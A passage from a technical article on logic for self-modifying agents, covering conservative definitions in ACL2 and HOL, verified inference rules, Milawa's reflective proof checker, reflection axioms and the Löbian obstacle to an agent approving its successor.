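Other non-terminating definitions are consistent and still not conservative, which is worse for an agent than an open contradiction. Add to PA a function s, with induction for formulas that contain s, and these equations:

- s(n) = 0 if n codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1
- s(n) = s(n + 1) + 1 otherwise

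As a program, s counts the steps to the next such code, and if PA is consistent it never finds one. Suppose within T′ that there is no such code. Then s(n) = s(n + 1) + 1 for every n, so s(0) = s(n) + n by induction, and setting n = s(0) + 1 gives a contradiction. T′ therefore proves ¬Con(PA), the statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. T′ is still consistent, because PA with ¬Con(PA) is consistent and can define s explicitly as the distance to the next code. A next code always exists in that theory, since padding a proof with repeated lines gives proofs with larger codes. A consistency check would accept this definition, but a termination check would reject it because PA cannot prove that the search ends.

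### Definition rules in ACL2 and HOL

Proof assistants are programs that help people write formal proofs and check every step. Their users add thousands of definitions, so the developers have had to turn the recipes for defining new symbols into rules that the software enforces.

ACL2 is a proof assistant for reasoning about programs in a dialect of Lisp. The course notes *Let’s check on our reading! How’s this going?* list its conditions for a definition, which include a new function symbol, distinct argument variables, and no free variables in the body other than the arguments. The function must also provably terminate. No algorithm can decide termination for all programs, so ACL2 searches for a proof, and the user has to help if it doesn't find one. ACL2's *About the Admission of Recursive Definitions* uses the example of a function that joins two lists. By default, ACL2 chooses the size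 of the first list as the measure and compares sizes in a standard ordering of the ordinals, which extend the natural numbers and also have no infinite descending sequence. The user can supply a different measure or ordering.

Once ACL2 accepts a definition, it adds an axiom equating the function with its body. *Reasoning About Programs* (Manolios, 2013) describes a teaching version of ACL2 in which this axiom applies only to inputs that satisfy a stated condition, the input contract. A separate theorem guarantees a property of the output for those inputs.

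ACL2 lets a user introduce a function h with a temporary definition, then keep only selected properties of h. If the proof that another function f terminates relies on the temporary definition, f's equation may impose a condition on h beyond those properties. ACL2's *SUBVERSIVE RECURSIONS* covers such cases and gives an example that avoids the problem, in which f(i, n) calls f(i − 1, h(n)) until i reaches 0. Since i decreases on each call regardless of h, the termination proof doesn't depend on h.

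Higher-order logic (HOL), which underlies a family of proof assistants, takes a stricter approach. Every expression has a type, such as bool for truth values, ind for an infinite collection of individuals, or a type of functions. *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2018) sets out two rules for definitions.

The rule for constants allows c = t if c is new, t contains no free variables, and every type variable in t also appears in the type of c. Without the last condition, we could define a truth value c as "the type α has at most two objects", with α standing for any type. Taking α to be bool makes c true, and taking it to be ind makes c false.

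The rule for types lets a user define a new type from the objects of an existing type that have a given property. The user must prove that at least one object has the property, because every type in HOL must contain at least one object. HOL defines the natural numbers this way, as the smallest subset of ind that contains zero and is closed under successor.

HOL has no separate rule for recursion. Tools translate a recursive definition into non-recursive ones and then prove the original equations as theorems. The tools contain tens of thousands of lines of code, but a small program called the kernel checks every definition and proof they produce. Kunčar and Popescu point out that a bug in the tools could make a correct definition fail but couldn't introduce a contradiction unless the kernel was also faulty. An agent that generates its own definitions could use the same arrangement, finding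 them with unreliable methods and accepting only those that pass a small checker.

### A cycle in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL, a popular member of the family, relaxes the rule for constants. It allows overloading, where one symbol can have separate definitions for different types. For example, ≤ can be the usual order on numbers and implication on truth values. A user can declare the symbol first and define its instances later, with other definitions in between.

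Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, show how this once let a user prove a contradiction in three steps:

1. Declare a constant c that can have any type, without defining it.
2. Define a type τ whose objects are True and the truth-value instance of c. The type is non-empty, because it contains True.
3. Define that instance of c as the statement "τ does not have exactly one object".

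If c is true, then τ contains only True, so it has exactly one object and c is false. If c is false, then τ contains True and False, so c is true. Either way there is a contradiction. The constant c and the type τ depend on each other, but the system checked for cycles only among constants.

A similar failure had occurred earlier. Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 barely checked overloaded definitions and accepted two that together made a statement equivalent to its own negation. Isabelle2007 added a better check, but it still ignored dependencies through types. Kunčar and Popescu discovered this gap in 2014, along with a separate error in the termination checker, and Isabelle2016 included a correction.

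The repaired system records which types and constants each definition uses, and imposes two conditions. First, no two definitions may cover the same instance of a symbol. For example, if c were defined as false on all pairs whose second member is a truth value and as true on all pairs whose first member is one, it would be both true and false on pairs of truth values. Second, no chain of dependencies may continue forever, even after substituting particular types for type variables. This rules out the cycle between τ and c. Kunčar and Popescu proved that any set of definitions satisfying both conditions is consistent.

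### From consistency to conservativity

The function s shows that consistency alone would not protect an agent. Kunčar and Popescu (2018) proved the stronger result that definitions in HOL, and in Isabelle/HOL under the repaired rules, are conservative over initial HOL, the logic without any user definitions.

Andrew Pitts had earlier proved that every standard model of a HOL theory expands to a standard model of the theory with added HOL definitions. In first-order logic, a result like this would imply conservativity, because every sentence true in all models of a theory is provable from it. The argument fails for HOL, where a sentence can be true in all standard models of a theory without being provable.

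The new proof instead translates definitions away. This is easy for constants, but HOL cannot state that a new type equals part of an old one. The translation therefore replaces a statement about all objects of the new type with one about the objects of the old type that have the defining property. For example, "every natural number n satisfies φ" becomes "every individual that has the natural-number property satisfies φ", with φ translated in the same way. This is safe only if at least one object still has the translated property. The evidence for this is the user's proof that the new type is non-empty, which may use earlier definitions, so the argument has to handle the definitions one at a time.

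The result holds over initial HOL but not over every theory in it. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's lead developer, gave a counterexample. The axiom that no type has exactly three objects is consistent with HOL, because all the finite types we can build from bool with function types have a power of 2 as their size. But a user can then define a type with the members 0, 1 and 2, which makes the theory inconsistent. An agent whose base theory contains axioms about the world therefore can't simply cite the theorem for initial HOL when it defines a new type. The first-order recipes don't have this limitation, since they work over any first-order theory T that proves the required existence or uniqueness statement.

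Overloading can also conflict with the acceptance rule. If an agent declares c and defines it later, the finished theory can be conservative over initial HOL, but the rule rejects the definition, just as it rejects c = 0 when c is already a symbol with no axiom.

Later work also covers theories that already contain definitions. *Conservative Definitions for HOL with Overloading* presents a 2020 theorem that enlarging a set of valid definitions doesn't change which formulas can be proved, among those that don't depend on the newly defined symbols. According to *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL* (2021), an earlier proof about models of overloaded definitions relied on wrong assumptions inherited from Kunčar and Popescu.

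### The size of unfolded formulas

The first-order recipes can always remove definitions, but the resulting formula can be very long. Let R0(x, y) be a formula of L that holds when a machine goes from state x to state y in one step. We define R1(x, y) as "for some z, R0(x, z) and R0(z, y)", which describes two steps. R2 uses R1 twice and describes four steps, and so on up to R30.

These thirty definitions are short, but if we unfold R30 by plain substitution, we get 2 copies of R29, then 4 of R28, and finally 2^30 (1,073,741,824) copies of R0. If R0 has 20 symbols, those copies alone contain more than 21 billion symbols.

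A different translation avoids the explosion. We can define R1(x, y) as "for some z, and for every u and v, if (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), then R0(u, v)". This means the same as the original definition but contains R0 once instead of twice, so thirty levels add only thirty such clauses. In *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, Avigad (2001) proved that we can eliminate definitions from proofs in any classical first-order theory that proves there are at least two objects, with at most a polynomial increase in proof length. PA is such a theory, so explicit definitions can't make its proofs more than polynomially shorter.

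Avigad proved the same bound for Skolem functions in theories that can code finite functions, such as PA. The bound depends on the kind of proof. Baaz, Hetzl and Weller showed that removing Skolem functions from cut-free proofs, which don't use intermediate lemmas, can increase their length exponentially, but never more than that.

An agent can accept the thirty definitions without unfolding them, by checking that each one introduces a new symbol and uses only symbols the agent already has. It has to unfold them when it must give a proof in L to a checker that uses only T.

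## Adding new inference rules

A self-modifying agent may want new rules of inference as well as new symbols, and a bad rule can do as much damage as a false axiom. The philosopher Arthur Prior showed how in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk", which joins two sentences and has two rules:

- from A, infer "A tonk B"
- from "A tonk B", infer B

The first rule is like one for "or" and the second is like one for "and". Together they let an agent infer any sentence from any other. The agent at the gate could start from 0 = 0, infer "0 = 0 tonk (right → G)", and then infer "right → G", which permits it to press the switch with no wire.

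Prior was attacking the view that rules of inference are enough to give a connective its meaning. Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that they can be enough, but that new rules must be conservative because they are added to an existing practice of inference. If neither the assumptions nor the conclusion contains the new connective, the new rules must not allow a derivation that was impossible before. Tonk fails this requirement because its rules allow us to derive 0 = 1 from 0 = 0.

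Belnap's condition covers derivations from any assumptions, so it is stricter than a condition on theorems alone. The difference matters for an agent that later gains new axioms.

### A proof checker that accepts new rules

Mathematicians add rules informally all the time. Once they have the associative and distributive laws, they rearrange algebraic expressions without citing a law at each step. Davis and Schwartz (1977), the logician Martin Davis and the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz, designed a proof checker that could acquire such shortcuts. Their work appeared in a journal in 1979. They wanted the checker to have three properties:

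- *Soundness*: it certifies only correct proofs.
- *Extensibility*: users can add symbols, notation and rules of inference.
- *Stability*: these additions do not damage soundness.

The checker keeps a library of verified sentences and a library of rules. Each rule is a mechanical test of whether a conclusion follows from given premises. To add a rule, the user submits the test, a "justifying sentence" and a proof of that sentence. The justifying sentence states that whenever the test accepts a step whose premises are all theorems, the conclusion is a theorem too. If the proof is correct, the checker adds the rule.

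For example, a user could add a rule that accepts any algebraic identity a certain algorithm can confirm. The proof of the justifying sentence would formalise the usual argument that the algorithm is correct. After that, each such identity would take one line to prove.

Davis and Schwartz defined the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that makes the checker accept it, or infinity if there is none. Adding rules in this way never makes an infinite difficulty finite, by their stability theorem. They conjectured that it would greatly reduce the difficulty of large classes of sentences, but could not prove this. If they were right, an agent could use such rules to find its proofs sooner without gaining permission for any new action.

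### Derived, verified and admissible rules

Artemov (1999), in *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, interprets stability as conservativity when verified rules are added. He distinguishes three properties that a rule leading from A to B can have:

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Derived | T proves "if A, then B" |
| Verified | T proves "if Prov_T(A), then Prov_T(B)" |
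| Admissible | if T proves A, then T proves B |

If a rule has several premises, A stands for all of them joined by "and". The condition must hold for every instance of the rule.

A rule that adds no symbols is conservative exactly when it is admissible. If the rule is admissible, its first use in any proof starts from a premise that T proves, so T also proves the conclusion. The same then holds for each later use in turn, so the rule adds no theorems. If the rule is not admissible, T proves some premise A but not the conclusion B, and adding the rule makes B a new theorem.

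An agent cannot check every theorem of T to see whether a rule is admissible, but it can look for a proof that the rule is derived or verified. Every derived rule is both verified and admissible. For instance, the rule "from 'A or B', infer 'B or A'" is derived because T proves "if A or B, then B or A".

The rule "from φ, infer Prov_T(φ)" is verified but not derived. It is verified because T proves Prov_T(φ) whenever it proves φ, a fact used in the proof of Gödel's theorem, and T can prove this general fact about itself.

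The rule isn't derived. Let T be PA and φ be Con(PA). If the rule were derived, PA would prove "if Con(PA), then PA proves Con(PA)". But PA also proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, "if Con(PA), then PA does not prove Con(PA)". PA would therefore refute Con(PA), which is impossible because PA is sound and Con(PA) is true.

A derived rule remains derived when the agent adds axioms, since the old proof of the implication is still a proof, but a verified rule can then lead to false conclusions. Suppose the agent sees that the gate is open and adds this fact to T as an axiom. The rule "from φ, infer Prov_T(φ)" then yields "T proves that the gate is open", which is false if Prov_T still refers to the old theory. If the agent adds Con(PA) to PA, the same rule yields "PA proves Con(PA)". This is a contradiction, because the extended theory also proves the opposite by Gödel's second incompleteness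 theorem.

Belnap's stricter condition would have excluded this rule from the start, since using a new axiom amounts to reasoning from an assumption. Among rules without new symbols, only derived rules satisfy his condition. An agent that uses rules it has verified but not derived must recheck them, with Prov referring to its current theory, whenever it learns a new axiom.

### When verified rules are safe

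Adding a derived rule is always conservative. To remove the rule from a proof, we replace each use with T's proof of "if A, then B", followed by modus ponens. This is a simple mechanical operation on proofs, so T can prove that adding the rule is conservative. Artemov notes that the proof assistant Nuprl extends itself this way, with procedures that combine existing rules.

The reflection rule is "from Prov_T(φ), infer φ". Artemov proves that adding any verified rule to T is conservative exactly when the reflection rule is admissible in T.

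Suppose first that the reflection rule is admissible, that T proves A, and that one use of a verified rule leads from A to B.

1. Since T proves A, it proves Prov_T(A).
2. The rule is verified, so T proves "if Prov_T(A), then Prov_T(B)". Hence T proves Prov_T(B).
3. The reflection rule is admissible, so T proves B.

Applying this argument to each use in turn shows that the new rule adds no theorems.

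Conversely, suppose that adding verified rules to T is always conservative and that T proves Prov_T(φ). Then the rule "from 0 = 0, infer φ" is verified, because T proves that its conclusion is provable. Adding the rule makes φ a theorem. Since the extension is conservative, T already proved φ, so the reflection rule is admissible.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but fails this test. It contains PA and proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves that it is inconsistent itself and that every sentence is therefore provable in it. This theory so verifies every rule, including "from 0 = 0, infer 0 = 1". An agent with this theory could adopt that rule after checking a correct proof of the justifying sentence, and it would then have permission to take every action.

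The usual way to exclude such theories is to assume ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property P" while also proving, for each particular number, that this number lacks P. PA + ¬Con(PA) is not ω-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA but also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. Every sound theory of arithmetic is ω-consistent.

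The reflection rule is admissible in an ω-consistent theory. Suppose T proves that some number codes a proof of φ. If no number did, T would also prove, for each number, that it doesn't code a proof of φ, so T would not be ω-consistent. Some number must therefore code a proof of φ, so T proves φ.

Davis and Schwartz relied on a weaker assumption of the same kind for their stability theorem, namely that if their system proves that some number passes a check, then some number does pass it. They pointed out that the system could not prove this about itself, because it would then prove its own consistency. Artemov's version of this result is that no ω-consistent theory T proves its own stability:

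1. Suppose T proves that adding verified rules to T is always conservative. By the equivalence above, which T can also prove, T proves "if Prov_T(Prov_T(φ)), then Prov_T(φ)" for every φ.
2. Let φ be 0 = 1. Then T proves "if T proves Prov_T(0 = 1), then Prov_T(0 = 1)".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves Prov_T(0 = 1).
4. T also proves, for each particular number, that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1. T is therefore not ω-consistent.

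An agent with a sound theory can add verified rules safely, but it can't prove from its own axioms that this policy is safe. A stronger theory can prove it, but the same question arises for that theory.

### Rules that come with a proof converter

Artemov avoids this problem by requiring more evidence for each rule. Prov_T(A) states only that some number codes a proof of A. Let Proof_T(p, A) be the sentence that the particular number p codes one. A rule from A to B is explicitly verified if there is a computable function f, defined for every input, such that T proves the following for all p:

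if Proof_T(p, A), then Proof_T(f(p), B).

The function f converts every proof of the premise into a proof of the conclusion. An explicitly verified rule is also verified, but the converse can fail. In PA + ¬Con(PA), the rule "from 0 = 0, infer 0 = 1" is verified but not explicitly verified. For it to be explicitly verified, f would have to produce a particular number that the theory proves codes a proof of 0 = 1, but the theory refutes this for every particular number.

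Artemov calls his approach explicit reflection. It depends on the fact that, for any particular number p and any sentence φ, T proves "if Proof_T(p, φ), then φ". To find a proof of this implication, we check whether p codes a proof of φ. If it does, T proves φ and therefore the implication. If it does not, T proves that Proof_T(p, φ) is false, which also makes the implication provable. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns the claim that some unspecified number codes a proof.

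Adding an explicitly verified rule is conservative, and T can prove this without assuming its own consistency. The translation goes through a proof in T′ in order, keeping every old step and applying f wherever the new rule occurs. The result is a proof of the same sentence in T.

In some theories with constructive logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is true or false, a suitable f exists for every verified rule. But T cannot prove this general fact about itself, so Artemov recommends that designers construct f directly.

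Explicit reflection does not remove the difficulty with successors. T proves "if Proof_T(p, c → G), then c → G" separately for each p. A parent that approves its successor in advance needs to prove a single statement that covers all p. That statement is equivalent to "if Prov_T(c → G), then c → G", which the parent could not prove before because of Löb's theorem.

### Milawa's levels of proof checker

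*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Jared Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a theorem prover that extends itself with verified rules. Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, whose powerful but complicated proof methods no one had formally verified. Davis lists around forty reasoning errors that ACL2's developers fixed between 1998 and 2009, in areas such as arithmetic, tautology checking and termination.

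Milawa starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of these lines form the Level 1 proof checker, which accepts only the primitive rules of the logic. The "switch" command replaces the current checker with a new one, but only if the user has proved the new checker's fidelity. Fidelity means that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, a Level 1 proof of φ exists.

Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, including the one that swaps the two sides of "or". Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, derive it from two primitive rules. One allows "not A, or A" for any A. The other, called cut, leads from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". The derivation has three lines:

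1. A or B (the premise).
2. Not A, or A.
3. B or A (by cut, with A in place of C).

A program called a builder takes a proof of "A or B" and produces a Level 1 proof of "B or A" by adding steps to it. Davis proved that, for each builder, if the input has the right form, the output is a well-formed proof object with the intended conclusion. Davis also proved that if Level 1 accepts the input, it accepts the output. The builder is therefore a function f of the kind Artemov requires, although the switch command requires only a proof that a Level 1 proof exists.

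Once Milawa has switched to Level 2, it accepts the swap as a single step and doesn't run the builder. In the talk abstract *Milawa*, Davis's supervisor, Moore, explains that the Level 1 proof does not have to be generated because Davis has proved that it exists.

Davis (2007), in *A Trustworthy, Extensible Theorem Prover*, his thesis proposal, showed how a proof at a higher level would lead to an ordinary theorem. In outline, if p is a Level 2 proof of φ:

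1. Whenever Level 2 accepts a proof, its conclusion is provable at Level 1 (fidelity).
2. Level 2 accepts p, and the conclusion of p is φ (by running the programs).
3. So φ is provable at Level 1.
4. So φ (by the reflection rule).

The fidelity claim covers every list of axioms, so it remains true if the user later adds definitions or even false axioms. This avoids the problem with the rule "from φ, infer Prov_T(φ)", which referred to a theory that the agent had since extended.

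Davis developed ten new checkers, each able to accept larger steps than the one before. He first used Level 11, without trusting it, to find proofs of fidelity for all the levels. He then mechanically translated each level's proof into one that the level below could check. The fidelity proof for Level 2, which had to be a full Level 1 proof, involved 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 GB, although about 80 per cent of the definitions and theorems came from general libraries.

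Davis and Myreen compare the levels on the theorem that Milawa's evaluator is faithful to the logic. The evaluator computes, for instance, that the factorial of 5 is 120. The sizes are in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What the level adds | Size of proof (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules only | not completed | not completed |
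| 2 | simple propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | recorded reasoning about equivalent terms | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | main algorithm for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | recorded steps of rewriting | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
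| 10 | rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining proof methods | 27 | 163 |

Checking the proof takes almost nine hours at Level 2 but less than three minutes at Level 11. The attempt to build a Level 1 version ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB.

The complete collection has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 GB. Davis checked it on several computers with different implementations of Lisp to reduce the chance that a fault in one of them would hide an error. The successful runs took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some Lisp systems crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

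### Soundness down to the machine code

Fidelity makes Level 11 as trustworthy as Level 1, but an error in the logic, the kernel or the Lisp system could still let Milawa accept a false sentence. The last step of Davis's derivation, which uses the reflection rule, also assumes that if Milawa's logic proves that a Level 1 proof exists, then one does. If that assumption were false, a faulty checker could pass the fidelity test. Given the results above, Milawa can't rule this out by proving its own stability.

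Davis and Myreen therefore used a different proof assistant, HOL4, a member of the HOL family. They proved that the logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs this code correctly. They had developed Jitawa for Milawa because existing Lisp systems were too large to verify. It consists of 8,200 lines of verified x86 machine code.

Their main theorem combines these results. When Milawa's kernel runs on Jitawa, every sentence it accepts is true in the intended interpretation of the logic, however the user extends the checker. These sentences include the fidelity claims. If a fidelity claim is true, every sentence that the new checker accepts has a Level 1 proof, so the new rules are conservative.

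The theorem does not cover a C program of about 200 lines that allocates memory before the verified code starts. Davis and Myreen also relied on HOL4 and on a mathematical model of the processor, which an actual chip may not match. Jitawa is slow, taking five days to process all the levels, about eight times as long as a leading ordinary Lisp system.

### The case for fully expanded proofs

An agent wouldn't need all this work if it could expand every new rule into primitive steps. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, defends this alternative, which goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system. In such a system, a theorem is a protected type of data that only the primitive rules can create. HOL, which follows this design, has eight primitive rules. Users can write programs that combine these rules freely. As with HOL's tools for definitions, a mistake in such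 a program can't produce a false theorem, so the user never has to prove the program correct. Harrison thinks that proof is usually harder than writing the program to use primitive steps.

Critics had long objected that this approach was too slow for large proofs. Harrison quotes several of them, including Davis and Schwartz, who also complained that users of LCF could only combine existing rules. He looked for theoretical arguments or case studies showing that the approach was too slow and found none. He also cites Rob Arthan, who asked whether there are natural problems that an algorithm can decide in reasonable time but for which no one can feasibly find a proof in primitive steps. According to Harrison, no one had answered this question convincingly.

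The algebraic shortcuts that Davis and Schwartz wanted are not a clear example of a need for new inference rules. To prove that two sums of the same n numbers in different orders are equal, a careful program needs a number of primitive steps roughly proportional to n log n, which is manageable even for long sums. Harrison adds that HOL's users spend most of their time working out how to prove a theorem, so a faster checker might not help them much.

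Milawa provides some of the missing evidence. Davis had already written a version of each of his proof methods that produced full Level 1 proofs, and he originally planned to use these versions to verify Level 11 directly. The proofs became too large to be practical, so he introduced the intermediate levels.

HOL might not have had the same trouble, because it can discard the steps of a proof once it has created the theorem, whereas Milawa has to store the whole proof. Davis and Myreen also expect proofs to be much shorter in HOL's more expressive logic. Davis, whose dissertation committee included Harrison, accepted that full proofs are often practical in LCF-style systems.

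Whether an agent should expand each use of a new rule or verify the rule in advance depends partly on how often it will use the rule. An agent that needs the rule only a few times can expand each use and avoid the reflection rule altogether. Verifying the rule takes a large initial effort, but the agent can then use it any number of times without producing the longer expanded proofs.

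## Adding trust in one's own proofs

A reflection axiom for T is a sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", written Prov_T(φ) → φ. Together, the reflection axioms for every sentence φ of L express the soundness of T as closely as L allows. These axioms contain no new symbols, so adding them is conservative only if T already proves them all.

If T is consistent, adding the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ of its language L is not conservative. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T refutes 0 = 1, so the extended theory proves that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T), so the extension has a new theorem in L.

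Löb's theorem covers the other instances. T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ only if T proves φ, so an agent that follows the acceptance rule can add the reflection axiom for φ only after proving φ, when the axiom is no longer useful.

If T is sound, the reflection axioms that the rule excludes are true. If T proves φ, then φ is true, and if it doesn't, the implication holds trivially. Suppose another agent's goal is to keep the gate shut forever, and one of its actions starts a program that opens the gate if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Starting the program is harmless if T is consistent, but the agent can never take this action using T alone. If it did, the action sentence would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove it, and T would then prove Con(T). With the reflection axioms, the agent can prove in a few lines what it needs to be permitted to act.

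If T is consistent but unsound, adding the same axioms can make it inconsistent. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding its reflection axioms produces a contradiction. An agent using T alone can't tell whether T is sound.

### The Löbian obstacle

A parent that reasons in T and builds a successor that reasons in T′ needs reflection axioms for T′. If the successor has infinitely many possible actions, the parent needs one statement that covers them all: for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). Logicians call this uniform reflection, and from here on "reflection axioms" includes it.

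Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work out what a parent could do with such axioms. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only when it has a proof that another action has at least as high an expected utility. Rewriting itself is one of its actions. Suppose the new version has the same design, with a theory T′ and a fallback policy of its own, and T proves that this new fallback is at least as good as the old one. The parent can then reason as follows:

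1. By its source code, the successor either follows its fallback or has found a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
2. By the reflection axioms for T′, that action really is at least as good.
3. So the successor does at least as well as its own fallback, and therefore at least as well as the parent's.

A human designer would give this argument for building such an agent. However, if T′ is T, the second line requires T to prove its own reflection axioms, which makes T inconsistent. Even if T proves only the one instance used here, Löb's theorem implies that T also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which makes the fallback the worst policy available.

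Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. A parent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound can approve only a weaker successor. Suppose the parent's theory T and the successor's theory T′ are both consistent, and T proves the reflection axioms for T′. If T′ proves φ, then T can check the proof, so T proves Prov_T′(φ) and hence φ. T therefore proves everything T′ proves, and it also proves Con(T′), which T′ does not.

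In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing a successor. If the agent reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't justify even this choice by the general argument.

A successor that reasons in a conservative extension of T is no easier to approve than one that reasons in T, because the parent still cannot in general infer φ from "T proves φ". If T proves that T′ is conservative over T, then T proves that Prov_T′(φ) and Prov_T(φ) are equivalent for any φ in L. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the reflection axiom Prov_T′(φ) → φ only when it proves φ.

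The obstacle arises because the agent has an exact description of the theory it trusts. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, proves that, given some mild further axioms, a theory is untrue if it states both its own truth and which program generates its theorems. He also constructs true theories that narrowly avoid this combination. An agent that edits its own source code can't easily give up knowledge of which program it is.

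### A ladder of stronger theories

The simplest response is to start the agent in a stronger theory than it needs. Let T0 be PA, and let T_{n+1} be T_n with the reflection axioms for T_n. Since PA is sound, so is every theory in this sequence. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, which can approve one that reasons in T5. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't justify another in this way. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same construction starting from ZFC and find it unsatisfactory.

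Extending the sequence of theories doesn't remove the limit. Let Tω be the union of T0, T1, T2, .... It proves the reflection axioms for each T_n, but an agent that reasons in Tω must choose a particular T_n for its successor, and each later successor must use a theory earlier in the sequence. Logicians continue the sequence past Tω by numbering the theories with ordinals, but ordinals have no infinite descending sequence, so every descent still ends after finitely many steps.

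Logicians usually add such axioms repeatedly. In work published in 1939, Alan Turing iterated consistency statements through the ordinals and proved that every true Π1 sentence becomes a theorem one step above a suitable version of Tω. In 1962, Solomon Feferman iterated uniform reflection instead and proved that these stronger axioms eventually yield every true sentence of arithmetic.

Turing's proof shows that the unlimited knowledge these results seem to promise an agent comes from the choice of how to describe a theory. Let φ be a true Π1 sentence, and describe Tω by a program that lists T0, T1, T2 and so on until it finds a counterexample to φ. If it finds one, it instead lists the theory one step above the one it is describing. That higher theory has the axiom that the described theory is consistent. If φ were false, the described theory would therefore contain a statement of its own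 consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. The higher theory can prove this implication, and since it also has the consistency axiom, it proves φ. But to know that the program describes Tω, one must already know that φ is true. Climbing the ladder doesn't help an agent choose between such descriptions.

An agent that moves down the ladder of theories loses theorems of ordinary arithmetic as well as statements about proofs. The usual example is the Goodstein sequence. To construct one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, so that 3 is 2 + 1 and 4 is 2^2. We then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1, replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and takes more than 2^402,653,211 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in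 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA can't prove this.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft offered Goodstein's theorem as an example of what T1 adds to T0, but left the claim unchecked. It is correct for uniform reflection:

1. For each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the changing base with the infinite ordinal ω, which turns the sequence into a descending sequence of ordinals. Given the starting number, PA can prove that this descent ends.
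2. One recipe produces all these proofs, and PA can verify the recipe. So PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0".
3. T1 has uniform reflection for PA, so it proves that for every n the sequence from n reaches 0.

The weaker axioms, one for each sentence φ, would not be enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. Each of them is either a theorem of PA or a consequence of the true Π1 sentence "PA does not prove φ". Suppose PA with a true Π1 sentence π proved Goodstein's theorem. PA alone would then prove that a search for either the end of a given Goodstein sequence or a counterexample to π always halts. Since π has no counterexample, the search would always run until the sequence ended. That is impossible, because the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow the running time of every program that PA proves always halts.

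Suppose the agent at the gate can start a program that asks a visitor for a number and opens the gate when the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. An agent that reasons in T1 can prove that the gate will open whatever number the visitor enters. If it hands over to a successor that reasons in T0, the successor can't prove this.

### A descent that never ends

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to avoid the countdown by letting each theory in an infinite sequence trust the next, so that no theory has to trust itself. In its simplest form, D_n is PA with the reflection axioms for D_{n+1}, for every n. The definition is circular, because D_0 refers to D_1, which refers to D_2, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind.

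Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits this theorem to Harvey Friedman, Smorynski and Robert Solovay: if a program lists a sequence of theories that contain PA, and PA proves, for all n at once, that the nth theory proves the next one consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent. A short proof shows that none of them is. Let χ be the sentence "some D_n is consistent".

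1. Reason in PA + χ, and choose an n for which D_n is consistent. D_n proves that D_{n+1} is consistent, so it proves χ. It also contains PA. So PA + χ is consistent.
2. PA + χ has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that no D_n is consistent.
3. D_n contains PA, so it proves that D_{n+1} is inconsistent. It also proves that D_{n+1} is consistent, so D_n is inconsistent.

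Herreshoff avoided this by attaching a condition to the axioms, which involves ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. From now on, let D_n be PA with the following axioms:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then the reflection axioms for D_{n+1} hold.

If ZF is consistent, PA can prove the condition for each particular n by calculation, so D_n proves the reflection axioms for D_{n+1}. An agent that reasons in D_0 can approve a successor that reasons in D_1, and so on forever. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that is the statement Con(ZF). The theorem about descending sequences therefore doesn't apply.

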